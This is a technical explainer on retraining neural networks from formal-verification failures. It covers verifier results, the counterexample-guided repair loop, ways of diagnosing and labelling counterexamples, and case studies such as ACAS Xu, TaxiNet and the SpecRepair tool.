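# Retraining machine-learning models from formal verification failures

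## Properties, verifiers and the retraining loop

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network behaves as required on every input in a stated set. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on example data. A low loss on the examples does not guarantee that the network behaves as required on other inputs. Verification aims to provide that guarantee for the whole stated set.

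A failed proof is useful because it often comes with a specific input on which the network misbehaves. Engineers can add that input, or a penalty derived from it, to further training and then attempt the proof again. If the proof succeeds, they have a verified model, meaning one with a mathematically proved property. This procedure leaves open what exactly to change after a failure, whether the repetition ever ends, and how much of the earlier proofs and of an authority's approval still holds once the weights change. Engineers can prove properties of the whole model for small control and perception networks. Language models are currently too large for that, so the verifier checks single outputs instead, such as a program the model wrote, and developers train on the verdicts.

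A property consists of an input set and an output set. A network has the property if every input in the input set produces an output in the output set. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) use this definition in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*. They call a collection of properties a specification, which a network satisfies only if it has all of them. A counterexample is an input in the input set whose output falls outside the output set.

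Researchers have studied local robustness far more than any other kind of property. It requires an image classifier to give the same answer for every image within some small distance of a given one, such as every image that differs from a photograph of a stop sign by at most a shade or two in each pixel. Other properties express rules about physical quantities, and the standard example comes from aviation.

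### ACAS Xu and the "clear of conflict" property

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a set of 45 small networks. Each takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading and the speed of each aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network applies. Every network scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict (no action needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the *lowest* score.

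Engineers have written ten properties for these networks. Property 2 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft itself. It applies at any angles when the distance is at least 55,947.691, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60, all in the networks' own units. In these situations, "clear of conflict" must never have the highest score. The lowest score wins, so a network that breaks the property ranks "do nothing" as the worst of its five options when there is hardly any danger.

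To search for violations by computer, one needs a number that measures how close an output comes to breaking the property. Such a satisfaction function is negative exactly when the output breaks the property. Write y₁ for the score of "clear of conflict" and y₂ to y₅ for the others. Property 2 holds if y₁ ≤ y₂, or y₁ ≤ y₃, or y₁ ≤ y₄, or y₁ ≤ y₅. Each of these conditions amounts to a difference, yᵢ − y₁, being at least zero. For conditions joined by "or" one takes the largest difference, since a single success is enough, which gives

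f = −y₁ + max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅).

(For conditions joined by "and" one takes the smallest, since a single failure is enough.) Two invented sets of scores show the function at work:

| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7 |
| Fails | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 |

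"Weak right" has the lowest score in both rows, so the aircraft receives the same advice. Property 2 constrains the ranking of the advisories but doesn't specify which one has the lowest score. A network can therefore satisfy the property and still order a needless turn, or violate it without visibly changing what the aircraft does. A proof establishes only that the network satisfies the property as written, which may not capture what people mean by safe flight.

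### Three answers

A satisfaction function f turns verification into a minimisation problem. Let m be the smallest value of f over the input set. The network has the property if and only if m ≥ 0. Running the network on any single input from the set and computing f gives an upper bound on m. Reasoning about the whole set at once can give a lower bound.

A verifier can therefore give three answers. If the lower limit is at least zero, it has proved the property. If it finds an input for which f is negative, it returns that input as a counterexample. If time or memory runs out while the lower limit is still negative and no counterexample has been found, the answer is "unknown". *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls these results "verified", "falsified" and "unknown" for α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. Boetius and colleagues reserve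 the word "verifier" for a search that is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists. Many tools meet that standard only with unlimited time, so in practice users have to deal with "unknown".

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses an example to show how a verifier can fail to prove something true. Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂. Since x₂ cancels out, z equals 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. Interval bound propagation, the verification method that needs the least computation, carries only a lower and an upper limit for each value from layer to layer. It correctly bounds y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, but it doesn't track that both depend on the same inputs, so it gives bounds of −4 and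 4 for z.

The property that z never exceeds 3 holds, but an upper limit of 4 does not prove it. A verifier can prove it by cutting the input square into four quarters at zero and repeating the calculation in each. In the quarter where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, y₁ lies between 0 and 2 and y₂ between −1 and 1, so z is at most 3. The other three quarters give limits of 3, 1 and 1, so z never exceeds 3 anywhere in the square. Alternating between bounding and splitting in this way is called branch and bound. It is the core of α,β-CROWN, which uses tighter bounds than plain intervals and processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

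Unlike a proof, a test covers only the inputs it tries. If the counterexamples to a property fill one ten-millionth of the input set, a million randomly chosen tests will miss all of them about nine times in ten. A falsifier improves on random testing by searching for low values of f, commonly by following the function's slope downhill. It can find counterexamples quickly, but an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that none exist.

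The latest annual competition of verifiers gives a rough measure of the difference between searching for counterexamples and full verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 186 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a property. Three verifiers settled every pair, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches downhill and then tries a quick proof, found 38 of the 47 counterexamples. SobolBox, built mainly as a falsifier, found 42. An engineer who relied on the basic search alone would have missed nine violations. That is still a good yield for a method that needs little compute, and it explains why people who retrain networks often run a falsifier first and keep the verifier for the end.

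### The loop

The full procedure for retraining a model from its verification failures runs in this order:

1. Verify the trained model against every property in the specification.
2. Diagnose each counterexample. The fault may lie in the data, in the training, in the design of the network or in the property itself.
3. Change the training data or the loss. One can add the counterexample with a corrected output, for example, or add a penalty that grows as f becomes more negative.
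4. Retrain, usually starting from the current weights.
5. Verify again, including the properties that held before, because every change of weights can break them.
6. Renew the assurance case, the structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The old proofs concern the old weights.

If step 5 produces a counterexample, the procedure returns to step 2. An "unknown" result is harder to handle because it provides neither a counterexample to train on nor a proof that would end the procedure. The engineer can allow more time, split the input set by hand, or train the network to be easier to verify.

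The research literature mostly treats a narrower, two-step version, the counterexample-guided loop. Boetius and colleagues state it as follows. Let θ stand for all the weights and let J(θ) measure how badly the network does its ordinary job. The ideal repair would

minimise J(θ) subject to f(network output at x) ≥ 0 for every x in the input set.

An input set such as that of Property 2 contains infinitely many points, so this problem has infinitely many constraints, and ordinary training cannot handle it directly. The loop replaces them with a finite list of the counterexamples found so far. Each round minimises J subject to the constraints at those points. A verifier then searches the whole input set for the input on which the new network has the lowest f. If that value is negative, the input joins the list and another round begins. Otherwise, the loop stops with a verified model. Bauer-Marquart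 and colleagues vary the scheme in their repair tool SpecRepair, which alternates a falsifier with retraining on a penalised loss and calls the verifier only when the falsifier finds no counterexample.

Boetius and colleagues trace the alternation of searching for violations and removing them to a 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella, whose method added the violations to the training set. They credit Goldberger and colleagues with first stating the algorithm in nearly its present form, in 2020. Related methods appeared earlier in model checking, where Clarke and colleagues published a counterexample-guided method in 2000, and in program synthesis, where Solar-Lezama and colleagues published one in 2006. In counterexample-guided synthesis, a generator proposes a program that is correct on a short list of inputs, and a checker looks for an input on which the program fails, which is then added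 to the list. The loop above follows the same procedure, with weights in place of the program.

The proofs that this kind of program synthesis eventually ends apply only to finite sets of possible inputs, so they do not carry over to networks, whose inputs are real numbers. Engineers still use the loop, and Li and colleagues present it as one of two main ways to train a controller together with a mathematical certificate of its stability.

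### What verifiers can handle

The loop can only work where the verifier does. The competition is the best public measure of that, because the organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost and under fixed time limits. It has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 main sets of problems; a year later Ladner and colleagues ranked thirteen on 24. α,β-CROWN won both times. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Its results on six of the sets give an idea of the range:

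| Problem set | Weights | Inputs | What each property covers | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | A broad range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Cersyve (safety certificates for controllers) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The entire bounded state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| SafeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | A box around rewordings of one sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
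| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny pixel changes to one image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small pixel changes to one image | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all pixels of one image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN resolved every problem on a network with 138 million weights but left more than a third unresolved on transformers about two thousand times smaller. This is partly because the organisers of the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets had removed the cases that a quick method could prove. The architecture also matters, since transformers (the family of designs behind language models) contain operations that are harder to bound tightly than the simple units of the older image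 networks.

The coverage column matters more for retraining. A proof for VGG-16 covers only inputs close to one photograph, so each photograph needs its own proof, whereas a proof for ACAS Xu or Cersyve covers a whole class of situations that the system may meet in use. These broader proofs exist for networks with a handful of inputs and some thousands of weights, where splitting the input set is computationally feasible. The guarantee for a verified model from a retraining loop therefore depends on which kind of proof it has.

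Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool exceeded 123. The true answers are unknown, and the set contains hardly any violated properties that could expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets, so its result is weak evidence that small transformers have become easy to verify.

None of the benchmark sets that Ladner and colleagues describe requires a proof about a language model. The closest is SafeNLP, in which a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers and the verifier examines only the two-layer classifier that takes those numbers as input.

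Exact verification is hard because a network can have too many cases to check one by one. Most of these networks consist of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function. An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 91 digits. Good bounds rule out most patterns without checking them individually, but no known method does so in every case.

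Nobody is likely to find a fast general method for verifying ReLU networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount that the 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex showed this problem to be NP-complete, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of hard problems. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a given logical formula true. The designer of one set of problems in the 2026 competition encoded such formulas as networks, turning each variable into an input between 0 and 1. One half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half produces a positive number whenever an input is not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample to the stated property is then an assignment that makes the formula true, and a proof shows that no such assignment exists. Four tools settled all 100 of these problems, which had up to 100 variables each. NP-completeness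 describes the worst case as problems grow, and many problems of practical size can still be solved.

Verification often runs out of memory before it runs out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. Its weights took up about 4 gigabytes, but verification needed almost 27 gigabytes at its peak. Dividing the work between two graphics processors halved the load on each. In deeper networks, their method of division made the bounds much looser, and an alternative that kept the bounds exact saved less memory.

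Finally, verifiers have bugs. In 2026 the competition's organisers penalised one answer from α,β-CROWN, 58 from nnenum and 94 from NeuralSAT, which nevertheless finished fourth. The runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalty, although an AI coding assistant had written it over two months. Anyone retraining a model can catch a false counterexample by running the network on it, except in borderline cases where rounding decides the result. A false proof is more harmful because it ends the loop early and certifies a faulty network. The competition does not yet require tools to supply proofs that others can check, but Ladner and colleagues name such a requirement as a longer-term goal.

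## Finding the cause of a failure and correcting the training data

A counterexample shows that a model breaks a property on a particular input, but it doesn't show why. The remedy depends on the cause. For instance, if the property is wrong, training the model to satisfy it makes the model worse. The table lists six possible causes, roughly from least to most effort to check. A label is the desired output paired with an input in the training data.

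| Cause | How to recognise it | Can retraining cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier error | The violation disappears when the real model runs on the counterexample | No; correct the verifier or its copy of the model |
| Another component | The system still fails when it receives the true value in place of the model's output | No; repair that component |
| Wrong property | The formula doesn't match its purpose, or the violation depends on an arbitrary threshold | No; it would build the mistake into the model |
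| Unrealistic input set | The counterexample could not occur in use, or would not matter there | No; narrow the input set |
| Missing data | The training set has few or no examples near the counterexample | Yes, with new examples |
| Wrong labels | Nearby training examples have labels that break the property | Yes, once someone has corrected the labels |

### Diagnosis in a model of earthquake damage

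Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, ran several of these checks on models with only four inputs. Lateral spreading is the permanent sideways movement of ground towards a riverbank or other open face when an earthquake liquefies the soil. The data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch after the 2011 earthquake, and 42% of them had spread. The inputs are groundwater depth, distance to the nearest open face, slope and peak ground acceleration, which measures how strong the shaking was.

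These models consist of decision trees. Each tree compares one input at a time with a threshold until it arrives at a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all its trees. There are finitely many combinations, so a verifier can in principle settle every property over the whole input range. Kumar wrote four properties:

- **A:** If the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, the model must not predict spreading.
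- **B:** Stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk when the other inputs stay the same.
- **C:** More than 2.5 kilometres from an open face, with shaking below 0.35 g, the model must not predict spreading.
- **D:** The same as C, but only for nearly flat ground, with a slope under 0.1%.

The baseline model classified 82.5% of the test sites correctly and broke all four properties. Kumar confirmed the violations by running the real model on every counterexample. This was sensible because the verifier worked on a translation of the model into logical formulas, which could differ from the model itself. The modelling software stores one constant separately from the trees, and a translation that omits it shifts every prediction. The software also rounds numbers to 32 bits while the verifier calculates exactly, so the two can place an input very close to a threshold on different sides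 of it. A proof can't be checked in the same way because it produces no input to run. To guard against a mistaken proof for one later model, Kumar proved property B in two ways, which took 0.6 and 480 seconds.

The verifier's counterexample to property A had groundwater at 5.001 metres, so Kumar tested whether the failure depended on the exact threshold by moving it in half-metre steps from 3 to 6 metres. The model violated the property at every setting. Property C's violations, by contrast, lie in a strip between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from an open face, on ground with a slope below 0.05%. Moving the distance threshold by five metres would apparently remove them, so an engineer could reasonably reconsider the property before changing the model. The strip is so thin that a grid of 1.6 billion test inputs missed it, whereas the verifier found a violation in 0.19 seconds.

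Missing data also contributed. Only four sites in the data meet the conditions of property C, and only one meets those of D. None of the four had spread, so their labels agree with the property, but four sites are too few to influence the trees much, and collecting more would require another earthquake.

SHAP, a popular diagnostic tool that divides a prediction into contributions from each input, would have been misleading here. Kumar applied it to a site with groundwater at 5.65 metres, where the model wrongly gave a 91% probability of spreading. SHAP ranked groundwater depth last of the four inputs. An engineer reading the ranking would see strong shaking and a steep slope and find the prediction plausible. The ranking correctly described the model, but it did not show that the model was wrong to give groundwater depth so little influence.

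Kumar's remedy was to retrain with monotone constraints, which force the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a given input rises. The study's baseline was a set of boosted trees. The study also included an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input and some terms for pairs of inputs.

| Model | Test accuracy | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraints | 82.5% | None |
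| Boosted trees, constraints on groundwater, distance and shaking | 69.3% | B |
| Additive model, no constraints | 80.1% | None |
| Additive model, constraint on shaking | 70.5% | B |
| Additive model, constraints on all four inputs | 67.2% | B, C and D |

The constraints on the boosted trees fixed only one of the four properties. Property B specifies the direction in which the output changes, so a constraint on direction enforces it. Property A concerns the level of the output. A model can predict steadily lower risk as the groundwater gets deeper and still predict spreading at 5 metres if the site is close enough to a riverbank. Even the fully constrained model predicted spreading at 5.003 metres, with a probability of 50.3%. Without the second verification, an engineer would not have known about the remaining violations.

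The fully constrained model lost more than half of the baseline's accuracy advantage over predicting "no spreading" for every site, which would be right about 58% of the time. Kumar mentions adding counterexamples to the training data as a possible extension, but did not try it.

### Faulty properties and contradictory labels

Mistakes in a property are easy to make, and a verifier cannot detect them because it checks only the formula it is given. Muraro's master's thesis, *Deep Learning Meets Formal Methods* (University of Padua, 2024–25), defines eight properties for HorizontalCAS, an open-source collision-avoidance system inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu. The description of property 8 requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close, but the formal condition printed beneath it specifies a strong left turn. Successful retraining would make the networks satisfy the formula even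 if it is wrong.

Two of the other properties cover intruders up to 60,760 feet away, although the system's own range ends at 56,000 feet. A counterexample at 58,000 feet would be mathematically valid, but the remedy would be to shorten the range in the property. Some counterexamples within the system's range also have little practical importance. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes a search on one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks for inputs at which a small change alters the advisory. Specialists in the system considered the results border cases that were not crucial enough to pursue. Near the border between two advisories, either may be acceptable, and retraining there can reduce accuracy without improving safety.

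Wrong labels and a wrong property both show up as training data that contradict the property. In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024) trained networks to score how appropriate eight tasks would be for a household robot in a given scene, using averaged human judgements as labels. Their first property requires mopping the floor to be the least appropriate task whenever a child is within 0.6 metres. A child is that close in 2% of the data, and the labels violate the property in three quarters of those cases, or 1.5% of all the data.

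The people who judged the scenes may have paid too little attention to the child. They may also have thought that carrying warm food past a child was worse than mopping, which is hardly an error. Verification cannot settle whether the rule or the human judgement should prevail, so someone has to decide. Zavatteri and colleagues gave the rule priority.

### Labelling counterexamples

Once the engineer has decided that the data are at fault, each counterexample needs a label before it can join the training set. (A penalty on violations in the loss does not need one.) Simulated scenes are the easiest to label, because a program that has drawn a car in an image already has the car's correct position.

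A second source is an existing model. The data behind the ACAS Xu networks are not public, so Boetius and colleagues sampled inputs at random for their repair experiments and used the original network's scores as the reference. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes test sets made in the same way, with 5,000 points for each network. This method preserves the old behaviour where it was acceptable, but on a counterexample the old network's output is what needs correcting. Such test sets also favour the faulty network, which has 100% accuracy by construction, because any corrections a repaired network makes on them count as errors.

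The property can also supply the label. Zavatteri and colleagues keep the input of the counterexample and change the network's output as little as possible. If the output consists of the scores y₁ to yₘ, they look for corrections s₁ to sₘ that

minimise s₁² + … + sₘ² subject to the corrected scores satisfying the property.

For example, a HorizontalCAS property may require "strong right" to have the highest score. (HorizontalCAS chooses the advisory with the highest score, unlike ACAS Xu.) Suppose the network gives 0.6 to "weak right", 0.4 to "strong right" and less than 0.4 to everything else. Raising "strong right" to 0.6 would satisfy the property with a squared change of 0.2² = 0.04. Moving both scores to 0.5 gives a smaller total squared change of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so the new label is a tie at 0.5.

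The method is automatic and changes little else in the network's behaviour, but the labels have two weaknesses. They lie exactly on the edge of what the property allows, so a network that reproduces one with a tiny error may still break the property. They also keep any other errors in the output, because the minimal correction changes only what the property requires.

A single new example has little effect among thousands of old ones, so both Padua projects add several training points for each counterexample. Muraro adds ten, which share the counterexample's input and have scores that differ by random amounts of up to 0.05. Zavatteri and colleagues use the verifier to find up to 50 counterexamples per round and generate 20 noisy variants of each, which makes at most 1,050 new points including the counterexamples. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, which is large for values scaled between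 0 and 1, and many variants are discarded because they break the property. In one series of 22 rounds, a typical round added between 200 and 400 points.

Training normally gives each example the same weight, so the ratio of new to old examples determines how strongly the corrections count. There is no agreed ratio. Muraro adds ten points to 53,792 old ones, a share of about 0.02%, and the effect builds up over many rounds. Image projects have added between 8% and 50% at once. A counterexample used for training can no longer serve as independent test evidence, so it makes sense to set some aside for testing before retraining.

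### Error tables and the choice of images

When failures are plentiful, the engineer can choose which ones to train on. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) compared several ways of choosing them for a network that finds cars in road scenes. They found the failures by testing the network on generated images, not by formal verification. Their generator pastes one to three cars, drawn from 36 models, onto one of 35 backgrounds and adjusts the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. An image counted as a counterexample if either precision (the share of the network's detections that are correct) or recall (the share of the actual cars that it finds) fell below 75%.

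The three main methods differ in how they pick the next scene:

- *Uniform random sampling* gives every combination of settings the same chance.
- *Halton sampling* follows a fixed sequence that fills the space evenly. For a single setting between 0 and 1, such a sequence begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8. Random points tend to leave gaps and form clusters, and the sequence avoids both.
- *Cross-entropy sampling* starts from a broad distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards the settings that have produced failures.

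A fourth variant samples at random but requires a minimum difference between any two chosen scenes. The network had learned from 1,500 images and scored above 98% on an ordinary test set for both precision and recall. For each method, Dreossi and colleagues collected 1,500 counterexamples, added half to the training data and kept half for testing. On these difficult test images, the original network averaged about 60% precision and 72% recall. Retraining raised the averages as follows:

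| Change to the training data | Precision gain (percentage points) | Recall gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cropping, flipping and blurring | 4.91 | 4.46 |
| Counterexamples, uniform random | 14.43 | 14.56 |
| Counterexamples, Halton | 16.05 | 14.57 |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy | 16.11 | 6.18 |
| Counterexamples, random with minimum difference | 14.95 | 14.26 |

Counterexamples helped about three times as much as ordinary image changes in most cases. Cross-entropy sampling produced a much smaller gain in recall, and Dreossi and colleagues attribute Halton sampling's better overall result to the greater variety of its images. The test images were all failures of the original network, so the gains measure how well retraining removed old failures but not how many new ones it created.

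A second experiment repeated the process over several rounds. The best network after the first round reached 82% precision on held-out counterexamples from that round, but a new search found images on which its precision was only 59%. Dreossi and colleagues then retrained with four different ratios of new counterexamples to existing data. At the three lower ratios, from 8% to 35%, precision on the first round's counterexamples fell to between 73% and 77%, even though the training set still contained examples of that kind. At 50% it rose to 86%. In the third round the 17% ratio did best on most measures, so the experiment doesn't establish a single best ratio. Accuracy on the ordinary test set remained above 98% throughout. Finding enough counterexamples took 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and the researchers abandoned a fourth round after more than 50 hours.

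To find patterns in the failures, Dreossi and colleagues record them in an error table. Each row is a counterexample, and the columns hold features such as the car model, the background, the brightness and the car's position. For features without a natural order, they count which combinations occur most often. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car facing away from the camera and the other cars facing towards it. They summarise this as a failure to detect white cars driving away on forest roads. This is a useful hint, but 13 of 500 is a small share, and one would also need to count how often the network handled such scenes correctly.

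For numerical features, the analysis finds the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. Lateral position had the largest value in that direction, followed by brightness and contrast. Dreossi and colleagues give two inconsistent interpretations of a large value. They first say it means the network fails regardless of the feature's setting, and later that the network is sensitive to the feature. The first interpretation fits the calculation better, because the table contains only failures.

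Error tables made the search more efficient. Restricting the generator to the suspicious combinations produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for uniform random sampling and 287 for Halton sampling. Retraining on 250 images chosen this way gave about the same accuracy as retraining on 750 random counterexamples. All the images were synthetic, so it is unknown how much of the gain would carry over to photographs.

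### TaxiNet

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes the failure, diagnosis and retraining of a complete system. The system, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet, steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses the image from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. A hand-written controller converts the two estimates into steering.

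The researchers, from Boeing and two campuses of the University of California, used a toolkit called VerifAI. It generates situations from a description of the environment, runs them in a flight simulator and records how close each run comes to violating the requirement. VerifAI acts as a falsifier, so the study proves nothing about situations it did not simulate.

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. Many of the simulated runs started as far as 8 metres away, so the researchers weakened the requirement for them. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres during the first 10 seconds and stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds. All the percentages below refer to this weaker requirement. The runs varied the time of day between 6 am and 6 pm, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle along 2,000 metres of runway.

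The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Boeing had not told the Berkeley team which images the network was trained on, so the team had to work out the causes from the failures.

Plotting the results against each setting showed that the system performed badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it. The airport map showed that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, where the camera could see neither the centreline nor the edge markings.

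The third problem was that, under a clear sky, the system did well at noon but badly between 2 and 3 pm, although the runway was bright at both times. Dark clouds improved the afternoon results. The researchers compared images and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they repeated the clear-sky runs at different times of day with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Because this experiment changed only the shadows, it gave stronger evidence of the cause than an error table could.

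The researchers also had to rule out the controller as the cause. They repeated the failed runs using the simulator's true position and angle instead of the network's estimates. Every run now met the requirement, so the failures came from the estimates, and retraining the network was a reasonable remedy.

They created new training sets of the same size as the old one:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
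|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, more images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the change in the second row, which involved no counterexamples. The original images evidently did not cover the range of conditions, and a broad new sample corrected that, including the problems with time of day and clouds. With about 4,000 runs, chance can move these percentages by a point or so. The Halton set's one-point advantage in the middle column is therefore negligible, but its advantage in keeping the aircraft on the runway is large enough to matter.

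The intersection problem persisted, and the last row shows the attempt to correct it. The researchers raised the share of images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres from 20% to 50%, and the share from the first 400 metres from 20% to 35%. Because the set stayed the same size, the share from 400 to 1,200 metres fell from 40% to 10%. The aircraft now rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. On the rest of the runway it did worse than with either of the two broader sets, even though the overall figure was higher. Fremont and colleagues suggest that larger training sets may be necessary. It is also possible that a single image without visible markings doesn't contain enough information to locate the centreline.

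Adding targeted images to an existing network's data worked even less well. The researchers continued training the 82% network with 20% more images. The result rose to 85% when the extra images came from the same broad distribution, stayed at 82% when they came from a failure-focused distribution that VerifAI had learned by cross-entropy sampling, and fell to 73% when they showed only the intersection. The learned distribution had located the failures, placing about 95% of its weight between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, where the network was weakest. But training on a narrow set of failures disturbed behaviour that had been acceptable.

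Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system. They note that TaxiNet was a simple prototype, never intended for deployment, and that they ran only one round of the process. Further rounds might have lowered the failure rate, but sampled runs could not have guaranteed that the system would never fail. Li and colleagues consider simple random sampling of the training data insufficient for controllers that need a proof.

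### Training on a verifier's counterexamples

The two Padua projects used complete verification in every round, so each successful run ended in a proof. Zavatteri and colleagues tried five network designs for the household robot, with three training speeds each. For the rule about children and mopping, all 15 combinations produced a verified model after 16 to 65 rounds. The average error on test data hardly changed, going from 0.059–0.066 before to 0.061–0.067 afterwards. Each round trained a new network from random weights, and training usually took far longer than verification.

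Their second property requires that mopping with a person within 0.6 metres never score higher than mopping with an animal that close. All 15 combinations succeeded again, some after only two rounds. One took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, and its test error rose from 0.060 to 0.161. By then the process had added 118,480 artificial examples to a training set of 8,840. The proof holds, but most of the training examples had labels derived from the property and the network's own earlier mistakes.

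Muraro applied the method to collision avoidance. The original ACAS Xu data is unavailable, so Muraro trained 40 networks on an open table of scores from HorizontalCAS. The networks divide up the encounters as the ACAS Xu networks do. Each has only three inputs because both aircraft fly at fixed speeds. Unlike in the robot project, each round of retraining continued from the current weights, made a single pass through the data, and took only a few seconds.

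| Property | Networks retrained | Average rounds | Average loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: intruder near on the left, advise strong right | 39 of 40 | 11.1 | 0.87 |
| 2: intruder straight ahead, "clear of conflict" not highest | 0 of 40 | – | – |
| 3: intruder far away on the left, advise "clear of conflict" | 14 of 40 | 3.3 | 1.03 |
| 4: intruder near, previous advisory weak right, advise strong left | 8 of 8 | 44.4 | 2.02 |
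| 5: intruder far ahead, advise "clear of conflict" | 40 of 40 | 6.7 | 1.18 |
| 6: intruder near on the right, advise strong left | 5 of 40 | 13.0 | 0.43 |
| 7: intruder far away on the right, advise "clear of conflict" | 15 of 40 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 8: mirror image of property 4 | 8 of 8 | 45.1 | 1.31 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 together | 40 of 40 | 13.9 | 1.29 |

Every attempt ended in a proof. Proving six properties together took hardly more rounds than proving the first one alone, because each round added corrected examples for every property that was still failing. The corrections did not contradict one another. Property 5 shares some inputs with properties 3 and 7, but all three require "clear of conflict" for those inputs.

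Some networks did worse than the average. One network's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 84.6% while it learned property 5, and another's fell from 99.5% to 91.4% when it had to satisfy all six properties. Developers would have to examine such networks individually before using them, regardless of what has been proved about them.

Properties 4 and 8 took about four times as many rounds as property 1. Muraro explains that both depart from the behaviour in the training table, so the old examples conflicted with the new ones during retraining. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with the table, and a network that obeys property 4 must disagree with it in places. An unusually slow repair can therefore be a sign that a property conflicts with the training data. Before a developer accepts the result, someone who knows aviation needs to decide whether the table or the property gives the right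 advice.

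## Retraining with penalties and editing weights directly

Muraro and Zavatteri and colleagues needed a corrected output for every counterexample before they could train on it. A penalty removes that need by adding a term to the loss that is zero if the network satisfies the property at the counterexample and grows with the size of the violation, so training finds an acceptable output. Other methods use a solver to calculate new weights directly, with little or no training. Either approach can end in a proof that the network satisfies the property, but they change the rest of the network's behaviour to very different degrees.

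### SpecRepair step by step

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues designed SpecRepair so that the slow verifier runs as rarely as possible, typically once per repair. The tool works as follows:

1. For each property, an optimiser searches the input set for the lowest value of the satisfaction function f. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any architecture.
2. SpecRepair gives each counterexample that the search finds a penalty weight of 1 and adds a penalty for it to the network's original loss.
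3. Training resumes from the current weights, using the original data and the penalised loss.
4. SpecRepair runs the retrained network on each counterexample. If some still break their properties, it doubles their penalty weights and trains again.
5. Once all of them pass, the optimiser searches for new counterexamples. If it finds any, the process returns to step 2.
6. If the search finds none, the verifier ERAN attempts a proof. If it returns a counterexample that the optimiser missed, the repair continues.

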